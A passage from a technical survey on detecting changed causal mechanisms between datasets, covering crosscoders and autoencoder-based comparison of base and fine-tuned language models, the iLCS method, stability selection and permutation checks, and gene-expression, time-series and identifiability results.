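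The analyst can instead match features between two models by the correlation of their activations on the same texts. This assumes that fine-tuning did not change when a feature is active, which is part of what the analyst is trying to learn. In variant 4, if the noise is the same in both datasets, the two versions of C have a correlation of 0.81. A threshold of 0.9 would discard C, the only variable whose mechanism changed. Decoder matching avoids this circularity but does not use activations, so it is best to use both methods and list any discarded features alongside the result.

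We can also train several dictionaries on each model and keep only the features that recur across them. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features contribute little to reconstruction or next-token prediction, even after allowing for how rarely they are active. Leaving them out therefore makes little difference on average text, but it could remove the rare features through which a narrow fine-tuning acts.

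### Starting both models from one dictionary

The analyst can avoid matching by applying the base model's dictionary to both models, so that feature i is the same function of the activations in each. This assumes that the fine-tuned model still represents its concepts in the same directions. Suppose fine-tuning adds a concept N whose direction has a cosine of 0.3 with the encoder's direction for B. The dictionary's feature for B then measures B + 0.3N. If A affects N with weight 1, the estimated weight of A → B rises from 0.8 to 1.1, although the true weight has not changed. If the dictionary leaves a larger share of the variance unexplained in the fine-tuned model, this is a sign of such new directions, but a rarely active concept may hardly change that share.

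The dictionary can adapt if training continues on the fine-tuned model. In staged fine-tuning, the analyst copies the base dictionary, changes either the model or the texts, and trains the copy further, then changes the other and trains again. Because each feature starts from its old direction, the analyst can follow it through the stages and separate the effects of the new model and the new texts.

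This works only if a feature that keeps its index also keeps its meaning. Extra training can move features even when the model stays the same. Gerasimov and colleagues built a dictionary from the most reproducible features of many runs, and some of those features became less reproducible after further training. The analyst therefore needs a control copy of the dictionary, trained on the base model for just as long and with the same texts. Only movement beyond the control's is evidence that the model changed.

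### Crosscoders

A crosscoder learns one dictionary from both models at once. For each token it computes a single activation $f_j$ for feature j, and it rebuilds the two models' vectors with separate decoder directions:

$$\hat h_{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b_{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h_{\text{tuned}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{tuned}} + b_{\text{tuned}}.$$

The lengths of the two directions suggest whether a feature belongs to one model or both. *Delta-Crosscoder* divides the length of the base model's direction by the sum of both lengths. A value near 1 marks a feature found only in the base model, near 0.5 a shared feature, and near 0 a feature found only in the fine-tuned model.

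Minder and colleagues showed that many of these "model-only" features are artefacts of the L1 penalty, which for each feature is $f_j$ times the sum of the two lengths. They identified two causes. One, which they call complete shrinkage, occurs when the penalty reduces a weak but real direction to zero. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.25 in the base model, and the penalty shortens each direction by up to 0.3. The lengths become 0.7 and 0, so the concept looks new in the chat model even though the base model already represented it at a quarter of the strength.

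In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents a shared concept with one chat-only feature and one or more base features. The combined L1 penalty on a chat-only copy and a base-only copy of the same feature is no larger than the penalty on one shared feature. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with identical directions.

Their test, latent scaling, asks how well a supposedly chat-only feature explains the base model's activations. It finds the multiple β of the feature's chat contribution that best fits each model's activations:

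$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \left\lVert \beta f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h_{\text{base}}(x) \right\rVert^2,$$

and likewise for the chat model. The ratio of the two values is near 0 for a new feature and near 1 for one equally present in both. In the shrinkage example, it is 0.25, the true relative strength. Running the test separately on the crosscoder's reconstruction and on its error distinguishes decoupling from shrinkage.

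On the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, the L1 crosscoder had 3,176 features labelled chat-only, and most failed the test. Minder and colleagues then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest activations in each batch and has no penalty that shrinks directions. Duplicate features are also wasteful under BatchTopK because they take up two of the kept activations. Most of the chat-only features in this second crosscoder passed.

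An intervention supports the new labels. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 features that the BatchTopK crosscoder ranked as most chat-specific, added half of them at a time to the base model's activations, and ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result. The top half closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions over the first nine tokens tested, compared with 6% for the bottom half. The same ranking failed in the L1 crosscoder.

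Even with BatchTopK, a comparison restricted to dictionary features would miss much of what chat training changed. Over full responses, the part of the chat activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than its whole dictionary did. The method also cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that has become active on different texts. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) instead forces 6% of the features to be shared, so that model-only features don't absorb common structure, and then sorts shared features by whether alignment training preserved, strengthened, weakened or redirected them.

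A more basic limitation of crosscoders for finding changed edges is that both models share a single activation $f_j$ for each feature. Regressing one feature's activation on another's therefore gives the same coefficient for both models, and every difference is zero. The analyst needs a separate activation for each model. *Delta-Crosscoder* computes one with each model's own encoder and averages the two before selecting the largest, so the analyst could use the values from before the averaging. But training constrains only the average, so one encoder's activations for a concept could be too low and the other's too high, which would bring back the problem of scale.

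### Differences, subspaces and fixed components

One can also train an autoencoder on the difference between the two models' activations on the same token. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares this design with a crosscoder on SmolLM2-360M, a small language model. The difference-based design assumes that the two activation spaces are aligned, which is reasonable after light fine-tuning but false for models trained separately.

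Difference features, like activations copied from one model to the other, reflect changes further upstream. They can also miss a cause. In variant 3, if the noise is the same in both datasets, C changes by 0.4B but B doesn't change, so the dictionary has no feature for B, the cause whose effect changed. The method is useful for finding the earliest layer with a difference. The analyst can then test edges with other variables.

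If features rotate within a shared subspace, the subspace can serve as the variable. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions of one run's unstable features explained the unstable features of other runs about as well as those of the same run. The edge from one subspace to another is then a block of weights instead of a single number. In the rotation table, the weights from B and D to C change from (0.50, 0) to (0.35, −0.35), but the pair's length stays at 0.50.

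Comparing only lengths would miss a real change in which C switched from B to D at the same strength. A better test is to describe the subspace by the same axes in both models and check whether the whole block is equal. This test is less detailed because it can only identify a group of features, not a single edge. The group can also be very large. The unstable features in GPT-2 had an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space, and two random subspaces of that size would overlap heavily by chance.

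Attention heads and MLPs avoid the matching problem, but they are coarse. A head can keep its label while its function changes, and one head may represent several concepts at once.

### Finding shifted factors without recovering them

A different approach is to leave the features unidentified and find only how many of the underlying mechanisms changed. Chen, Bello and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying General Mechanism Shifts in Linear Causal Representations*, show when this is possible. (Both also worked on iSCAN.) They assume that the measurements X are a linear mixture X = GZ of unmeasured factors Z, which follow a linear structural equation model. The mixing matrix G is unknown. Recovering the factors and their graph would, in earlier results, require a separate clean intervention on every factor. Finding the shifted ones takes only two datasets, under these conditions:

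- G is the same in both datasets, and there are no more factors than measured dimensions.
- The factors' noise terms are independent, and at most one is Gaussian.
- No two noise terms have the same distribution, even after a change of sign.
- Apart from its scale, each noise term has the same distribution in both datasets.

The factors need no shared order, and arrows may appear, vanish or reverse.

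Let $W_k$ hold the weights in dataset k, with row i for the arrows into factor i, and let $S_k$ hold the noise standard deviations on its diagonal. Solving for the standardised noise gives

$$\epsilon = M_k X, \qquad M_k = S_k^{-1}(I - W_k)\,G^{\dagger},$$

where $G^\dagger$ undoes the mixing. Row i of $M_k$ depends on the mechanism of factor i and on no other factor's, so the row stays the same exactly when that mechanism does.

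Chen and colleagues' algorithm, iLCS, follows from this:

1. Estimate the number of factors from the rank of the covariance matrix.
2. In each dataset, use independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for linear combinations of the measurements that are independent of each other. This gives the rows of $M_k$ in an unknown order and with unknown signs.
3. Sort the rows by a property of their noise, such as how often it lies between −1 and 1.
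4. Divide the total absolute difference between corresponding rows by the sum of their sizes, and flag the factor if the result exceeds a threshold.

If A, B and C were unmeasured factors, the row for C before mixing would be (0, −0.5, 1) in dataset 1, (−0.4, −0.5, 1) in variant 1 and (0, −0.9, 1) in variant 3. With a low enough threshold, the method would flag C in both variants, but it could not identify which incoming edge changed unless G were known. A change in C's noise alone would shrink the row without changing its direction, so checking whether C's rows in the two datasets are parallel would distinguish this from a changed weight.

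The method does not fix a scale or a set of directions for the factors, so the doubled C and the rotated features from the start of this section are not a problem. The noise has to be non-Gaussian because independent Gaussian noise terms of equal variance remain independent after any rotation, so ICA could not determine the rows.

In simulations with a million observations, iLCS had F1 scores of 0.90–1.00 with up to 10 factors, but only 0.54–0.67 with 40. One likely reason is that the simulated noise distributions became almost identical as their number grew, which makes sorting unreliable. The changes were also very large, with new weights between 6 and 8 where the old ones were at most 1 in absolute value. Variants 1 and 3 would both give a value of 0.12 if the factors were measured directly, so the threshold of 0.2 used for small graphs would miss them even with perfect estimates.

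Chen and colleagues also applied iLCS to a 50-question personality test, assuming five factors. Between men and women, the values were 0.64 for neuroticism, 0.63 for extraversion, and below 0.08 for the other three. They flagged the first two and cited psychological studies that found sex differences in both traits. Those studies mostly report differences in average scores, which $M_k$ does not measure. Step 3 could also have produced the two nearly equal values by swapping these two rows in one group, even if neither mechanism had changed. Comparing every row for men with every row for women would show whether this happened. Between the United States and the United Kingdom, no factor passed the threshold.

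A language model and its fine-tuned version could meet some of the conditions but not all of them.

| Condition | Base and fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|
| Same mixing matrix | Plausible after light fine-tuning; false if concepts gain new directions |
| No more factors than dimensions | Probably false, since dictionaries find many more features than dimensions |
| Non-Gaussian noise | Plausible, because most features are inactive on most tokens |
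| Independent noise | Doubtful, because the text drives all the variation |
| Distinct noise distributions | Hard to meet with thousands of similar sparse features |
| Same noise in both datasets | Plausible on the same texts if fine-tuning changed little |

If both models run on the same texts, the analyst could pair noise terms by their correlation across tokens, which could remove the need for distinct distributions. The number of factors is a harder problem. Keeping only a few dimensions of the activations doesn't help, because all the factors still contribute to them. The analyst would have to choose prompts so narrow that only a few factors vary. Even then, iLCS would give a list of shifted factors, and finding the changed edges into them would require stable features, which the analyst doesn't have.

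## Checking a reported difference

A false edge caused by low power, a hidden variable or a mismatched feature looks like a real one in a method's output. The analyst can catch many of these errors by rerunning the analysis on existing data, and more with new experiments.

### Comparisons in which nothing changed

The easiest check is to split one dataset in half at random and compare the halves. Both halves follow the same equations, so any edge reported as different is false. Some false edges are expected. With 100 variables and a 1% significance level, DCI could report up to about 50 on average. A count close to that of the real comparison is alarming, though. If the real comparison gave 60 edges and the two halves give 45, most of the 60 could be false.

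The smaller samples hardly affect DCI's false positive rate, but they make subtraction look worse than it is. In the earlier example with 200 shared edges, halving the data lowers the power of each test from 0.95 to 0.66, so about 90 of the shared edges look changed instead of 19.

The analyst should split the data by patient rather than by cell, and by text rather than by token. If both halves contain cells from the same patient, the check cannot reveal differences between patients, which could explain every edge in a comparison of two small groups. A stricter check compares healthy groups from two hospitals or laboratory batches.

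The analyst can also pool the rows, randomly reassign the dataset labels while keeping the original group sizes, and rerun the whole analysis, for example 99 times. If five or more of these shuffled runs give at least as many edges as the real labels, the p-value is at least 0.06, and the real result is hard to distinguish from chance. For two language models that read the same texts, the analyst should swap the labels within each text. For time series, they should shuffle long blocks instead of single observations.

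A result that passes this check shows that the datasets differ, but the reported edges may still be false. In an earlier example, a hidden variable affected B and C in dataset 2 only, and DCI wrongly reported B – C. Shuffling spreads the affected samples evenly over both groups, so the edge disappears from the shuffled runs and the false result passes the check.

### Stability selection

An edge that depends on a few unusual observations tends to disappear when the analyst leaves some of the data out. Stability selection, which Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann introduced in 2010, uses this to choose edges:

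1. Draw half of the observations from each dataset at random, without replacement.
2. Run the whole analysis on this subsample at several settings, such as different significance levels or penalties.
3. Repeat this about 100 times.
4. For each edge and setting, calculate the share of subsamples in which the edge appears. Take the edge's highest share over all settings.
5. Keep the edges whose share exceeds a threshold π, usually between 60% and 90%.

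If q is the average number of different edges that one subsample gives over all settings, and m is the number of candidate pairs, the expected number of false edges is at most

$$\frac{q^2}{(2\pi - 1)\,m}.$$

With 60 genes there are 1,770 pairs. If each subsample gives 50 edges and the threshold is 80%, the bound is about 2.4 false edges. The bound assumes that all false edges are equally likely to appear and that the method does at least as well as random guessing. The first assumption is doubtful for difference graphs. In variant 1, for example, A – B is an especially likely false edge because both variables affect C, whose equation changed.

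The procedure is also stricter than it seems, so an edge that fails stability selection may still be real. If an edge depends on a single test at the 5% level, requiring it to pass in 80% of half-size subsamples is about the same as testing it once on the full data at a level of 0.0003. In variant 1 with 200 observations per dataset, the forward test of A – C given B would then detect the change about 31% of the time instead of 88%.

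A stable edge can still be false, because a systematic error recurs in every subsample. For example, with enough data, the false change in B → C caused by standardising each dataset separately would appear in nearly every subsample.

Belyaeva, Squires and Uhler (2021), in *DCI*, describe a Python package that runs DCI and can combine its results across tuning parameters by stability selection. Looking at the results for each significance level separately is also useful. If DCI starts from the complete graph, lowering the level in its first stage can only remove undirected edges. An edge that vanishes after a small reduction, such as from 5% to 4%, has weak support. If an arrow reverses when the orientation level changes, the analyst should remove its arrowhead. When the difference comes from subtracting two separately learned graphs, a stricter level can also add edges, so the analyst should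 be suspicious of any edge that appears at only one level.

### Confirming an edge by intervention

Interventions can detect systematic errors that persist across all these reruns. In variant 1, the experimenter holds B fixed in both conditions and raises A by one unit. C should stay the same in the first condition and rise by 0.4 in the second. If C responds equally in both, the reported change in A → C is false.

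An experiment can also need less data than the original comparison. Suppose the experimenter holds B fixed and sets A to −2 or 2 at random. About 25 observations per condition then give 80% power to detect the change, compared with 161 for the regression, because A varies more and is no longer correlated with B.

The intervention has to match the claim. Knocking out a single gene shows its total effect on another gene, which can change even when the direct effect does not, as with A and C in variant 3. An analyst who expected a changed edge from A to C could mistake the change in total effect for confirmation.

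The data used to confirm a difference must also be new, as in the test on the union of two graphs. On new data, a false edge that arose by chance has only a 5% probability of passing another test at the 5% level.

### Extra checks for neural networks

When the datasets come from a language model and its fine-tuned version, the analyst can fine-tune the base model again on the same examples with a different random seed. An edge that changed in only one of the two fine-tuned models may be a real difference, but the training examples alone don't explain it. If the two fine-tuned models differ from each other in as many edges as either differs from the base model, the analyst can't attribute the changes to what the model learned from the examples.

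If the variables are sparse autoencoder features, the analyst should repeat the comparison with a dictionary trained from another seed. Many features have no counterpart in a second dictionary, so a missing edge there does not settle whether the reported difference is real. There is more reason to doubt the difference if both features have close matches, by direction and by activation, but the edge between the matches did not change between the datasets.

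The most direct test is to patch the reported edge in both models, on texts not used to find it. To test an edge from i to j, the analyst changes i by the same amount in both models, holds the other inputs to j fixed, and records the response at j rather than at the model's output. If j responds equally in both models, the edge does not differ between them on those texts.

### Gene-expression results

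Wang and colleagues checked DCI's results on real data against known biology. In ovarian cancer, they compared 78 patients with subtype C1 to 113 with other subtypes, using two groups of genes, 87 that control programmed cell death and 82 that belong to the TGF-β signalling pathway.

Among the cell-death genes, DCI found two hubs. BIRC3 had many incoming changed edges, and PRKAR2B had many outgoing ones. Wang and colleagues argue that PRKAR2B is the better target for intervention because changing it would affect many other genes. They note that researchers had already studied the protein it encodes as a target for cancer drugs. In the TGF-β group, the hubs were THBS2 and COMP, which earlier work had linked to chemotherapy resistance.

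An undirected method had also identified BIRC3, THBS2 and COMP as hubs. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Wang and colleagues gave DCI only the genes that the undirected method had linked to a change, so DCI could not have found hubs among other genes.

In a comparison of activated T cells with resting (naive) ones, the genes with the most outgoing changed edges were GZMB, which helps T cells kill infected cells, and UHRF1, which, according to knockout experiments, T cells need to mature and multiply. An undirected comparison would have added three more hubs that seem less important for activation.

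But Wang and colleagues chose the 60 genes because activation changes their levels more than tenfold. Many genes on such a list have a known role in activation, so a hub picked at random might also have had support in the literature. The knockout experiments show that UHRF1 matters, but not that its effect on any particular gene differs between naive and activated cells.

Choosing genes this way also makes changed weights hard to measure, because a gene that is barely expressed in naive cells varies little there. If its variance is 0.01 and the noise variance of the affected gene is 1, the estimated weight has a standard error of about 0.58 with the study's 298 naive cells, even with no other regressors. Only very large changes would then be detectable.

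Belyaeva and colleagues used a stronger check when they applied DCI to single-cell gene data, testing whether its results predict the effects of interventions. Unlike a literature search, this check can clearly fail, because the interventions have measured outcomes. It still tests the graph's predictions as a whole rather than each edge individually.

The next table grades results on real data by how easily the check could have exposed a wrong answer.

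| Result | Check | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Ovarian cancer and T-cell graphs (Wang and colleagues) | Hub genes fit published biology | Weak |
| Ovarian cancer graph from iSCAN (Chen and colleagues) | Same hubs as DCI, on the same patients | Weak |
| Intensive-care data (Ruer and colleagues) | Several methods agree | Weak |
| Kidney tumour graphs (Back and Choi) | Most arrows vanish after one shuffle of the locations | Moderate |
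| IT-monitoring data (Ruer and colleagues) | Experts had named the root causes | Moderate, but only one failure |
| Gene regulation in single cells (Belyaeva and colleagues) | Predicted effects of interventions | Strong |
| Perturbation targets from CDN (Wu and colleagues) | Known targets in a cell line left out of training | Strong, but for variables rather than edges |

### The time-series study

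Ruer and colleagues tested nine methods on simulated and real time series. Four were their own versions of DCI and LDiffPC, and two were adaptations of iSCAN and of the method of Malik and colleagues. The seventh, tPCUnion, learns a separate graph for each regime. The last two, RCD and MicroCause, are existing tools for finding root causes. RCD treats the regime as a variable, and MicroCause uses a random walk through a learned graph.

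The simulated systems had three, five, seven or nine series, with weights between 0.2 and 0.8 in absolute value. Each anomaly changed weights on the edges into one series, the only root cause, without adding or removing edges. In one setting, a single incoming weight changed. In a second, all of them changed. A third also required the series to have at least two incoming edges.

An undirected edge leaves two possible root causes, and the scores depend on whether these count. A method that finds one correct but undirected edge gets an F1 score of 0 if only confirmed root causes count, and 0.67 if both possible ones do.

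When only confirmed root causes counted, the two DCI versions did best in the first two settings. LDiffPC often found the right edge but couldn't orient it. It caught up in the third setting, where two changed edges into the same series can form a collider. Its scores also improved when both ends of an unoriented edge counted as possible root causes. RCD was the best of the remaining methods. The ranking of the four new methods changed little across significance levels of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1.

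Each setting had only ten datasets. If scores vary between datasets with a standard deviation of 0.4, a mean of ten has a standard error of about 0.13, so small gaps between methods could easily be due to chance. The comparison with tPCUnion is also weak evidence about the repair described earlier, which tests every edge in the union of two graphs. According to the published pseudocode, tPCUnion tests only the edges it finds in both regimes and automatically reports any edge it finds in only one as changed. It therefore keeps many of the false differences that plain subtraction produces.

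This rule probably also made the results worse on the IT-monitoring data, where tPCUnion flagged all eight series, because PC misses many more edges in the small anomalous sample. The table gives F1 scores calculated from the published lists of flagged series. Experts had named two root causes, the database writer and message preprocessing, but only the first is plausibly a changed weight.

| Method | Series flagged | F1 if only the database writer counts | F1 if both named causes count |
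|---|---|---|---|
| The four DCI and LDiffPC versions | 4, including the writer | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| iSCAN version | 7, including both | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| tPCUnion | all 8 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| RCD | 3, including preprocessing | 0 | 0.40 |
| MicroCause | 2, including preprocessing | 0 | 0.50 |
| Version of Malik and colleagues' method | none | 0 | 0 |

The difference methods rank first only if the preprocessing step isn't counted as a cause. (The last column assumes that it was not among their three false positives.) Excluding it is reasonable when testing methods for finding changed weights, but an engineer would want to find both causes. Four series picked at random would also include the database writer half the time. All four versions produced the same graph, so they count as one success rather than four.

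The data also contain less information than the same number of independent observations would. The system recorded a value every minute, but each value summarises ten minutes of activity. If these ten-minute windows overlap, the 100 anomalous observations cover only about ten separate windows. Tests that ignore this overlap reject equality too often, which could explain some of the false positives. Comparing the first 500 normal observations with the last 500 would show how many edges the methods report when nothing has failed.

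The intensive-care data came from one patient and had nine variables, including heart rate, breathing rate and several blood pressures. Ruer and colleagues used an algorithm to find a point where one measure from the patient's heart trace changed, and compared the data before and after it. The LDiffPC versions identified breathing rate, heart rate and three pressures as possible root causes. The DCI versions gave a similar list but couldn't distinguish between two of the pressures. The iSCAN version identified only breathing rate, MicroCause two pressures, and tPCUnion everything except oxygen saturation. RCD identified only the heart-trace measure used to define the change, which no other method singled out.

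Nobody knows the true cause, and the only support Ruer and colleagues offer is that the methods partly agree. Since the DCI and LDiffPC versions use the same test to find changed edges, their agreement adds little evidence. A patient's condition also drifts, so any two stretches of the record might differ. Splitting the earlier stretch in two and comparing the parts would be a useful control. If the same five variables appeared again, the result would not be specific to the chosen moment.

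Time lags also multiply the number of possible tests. Nine series with one time lag make 18 variables, so a pair has 65,536 possible conditioning sets. A second lag raises this to about 34 million.

### What follows from a correct difference graph

*Causal reasoning in difference graphs* works out when one can use a correct difference graph to calculate the effect of X on Y in each dataset, and so the change in that effect. The main results assume a shared order and no hidden variables:

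- The *total* effect is identifiable if the difference graph has a directed path from X to Y, and a directed path also connects X with every other variable, in either direction. The analyst adjusts for the variables upstream of X.
- The *direct* effect in a linear model is identifiable if there is a directed path from X to Y, and a directed path also connects Y with every other variable. The analyst regresses Y on X and all other variables upstream of Y.

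If a directed path runs from Y to X instead, X has no effect on Y in either dataset. In all other cases, no single choice of adjustment variables is right for every pair of causal graphs that fits the difference graph.

Suppose dataset 2 combines variants 1 and 3, so that C = 0.4A + 0.9B + noise. The difference graph is A → C ← B. To find the direct effect of A on C, the analyst regresses C on A and B. This works because B is also upstream of C in the difference graph.

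The total effect of A on C is not identifiable, because the difference graph doesn't show how A and B are related. The edge between them did not change, and the data fit either direction equally well.

| Unchanged edge | Direct effect of A on C, dataset 1 and dataset 2 | Total effect of A on C, dataset 1 and dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A → B | 0, 0.40 | 0.40, 1.12 |
| B → A | 0, 0.40 | 0, 0.40 |

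The total effect rises by 0.72 in one case and by 0.40 in the other. An analyst who knows from timing that A comes before B can settle this by regressing C on A alone.

In variant 1, even the direct effect is not identifiable from the difference graph, which contains only A → C. The regression should include B if B is a cause of C but not if it is an effect of C, and the graph doesn't show which it is. This problem will be common because direct estimation works best when few edges changed, but both rules require every measured variable to have at least one changed edge.

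*Causal reasoning in difference graphs* applies the rules to the ovarian cancer graph that Chen and colleagues learned with iSCAN. The direct effect of BIRC3 on PRKAR2B is identifiable if the effects are linear, but the total effect is not. Adding a measured gene with no changed edges would make the direct effect unidentifiable too.

The rules also extend to datasets without a shared order, as long as no loop in the difference graph passes through X (for total effects) or Y (for direct effects). For example, obesity and type 2 diabetes can form a loop because obesity often leads to diabetes in the general population, but the onset of diabetes can lead to weight gain among patients on certain antipsychotic drugs.

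In simulations with 10 variables and 1,000 observations, adjusting for the variables that the rules select produced estimates of total effects about as accurate as those from adjusting for the true parents of X. Estimates of direct effects were slightly less accurate than those from adjusting for the true parents of Y. The simulations used correct difference graphs and only effects that the rules can identify.

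A single false arrow can make an unidentifiable effect seem identifiable. If the analysis of the combined example also wrongly reported B → A as a changed edge, the analyst would adjust for B under the rule for total effects. The estimated total effect of A on C would then rise from 0 to 0.40, while the true effect rises from 0.40 to 1.12.
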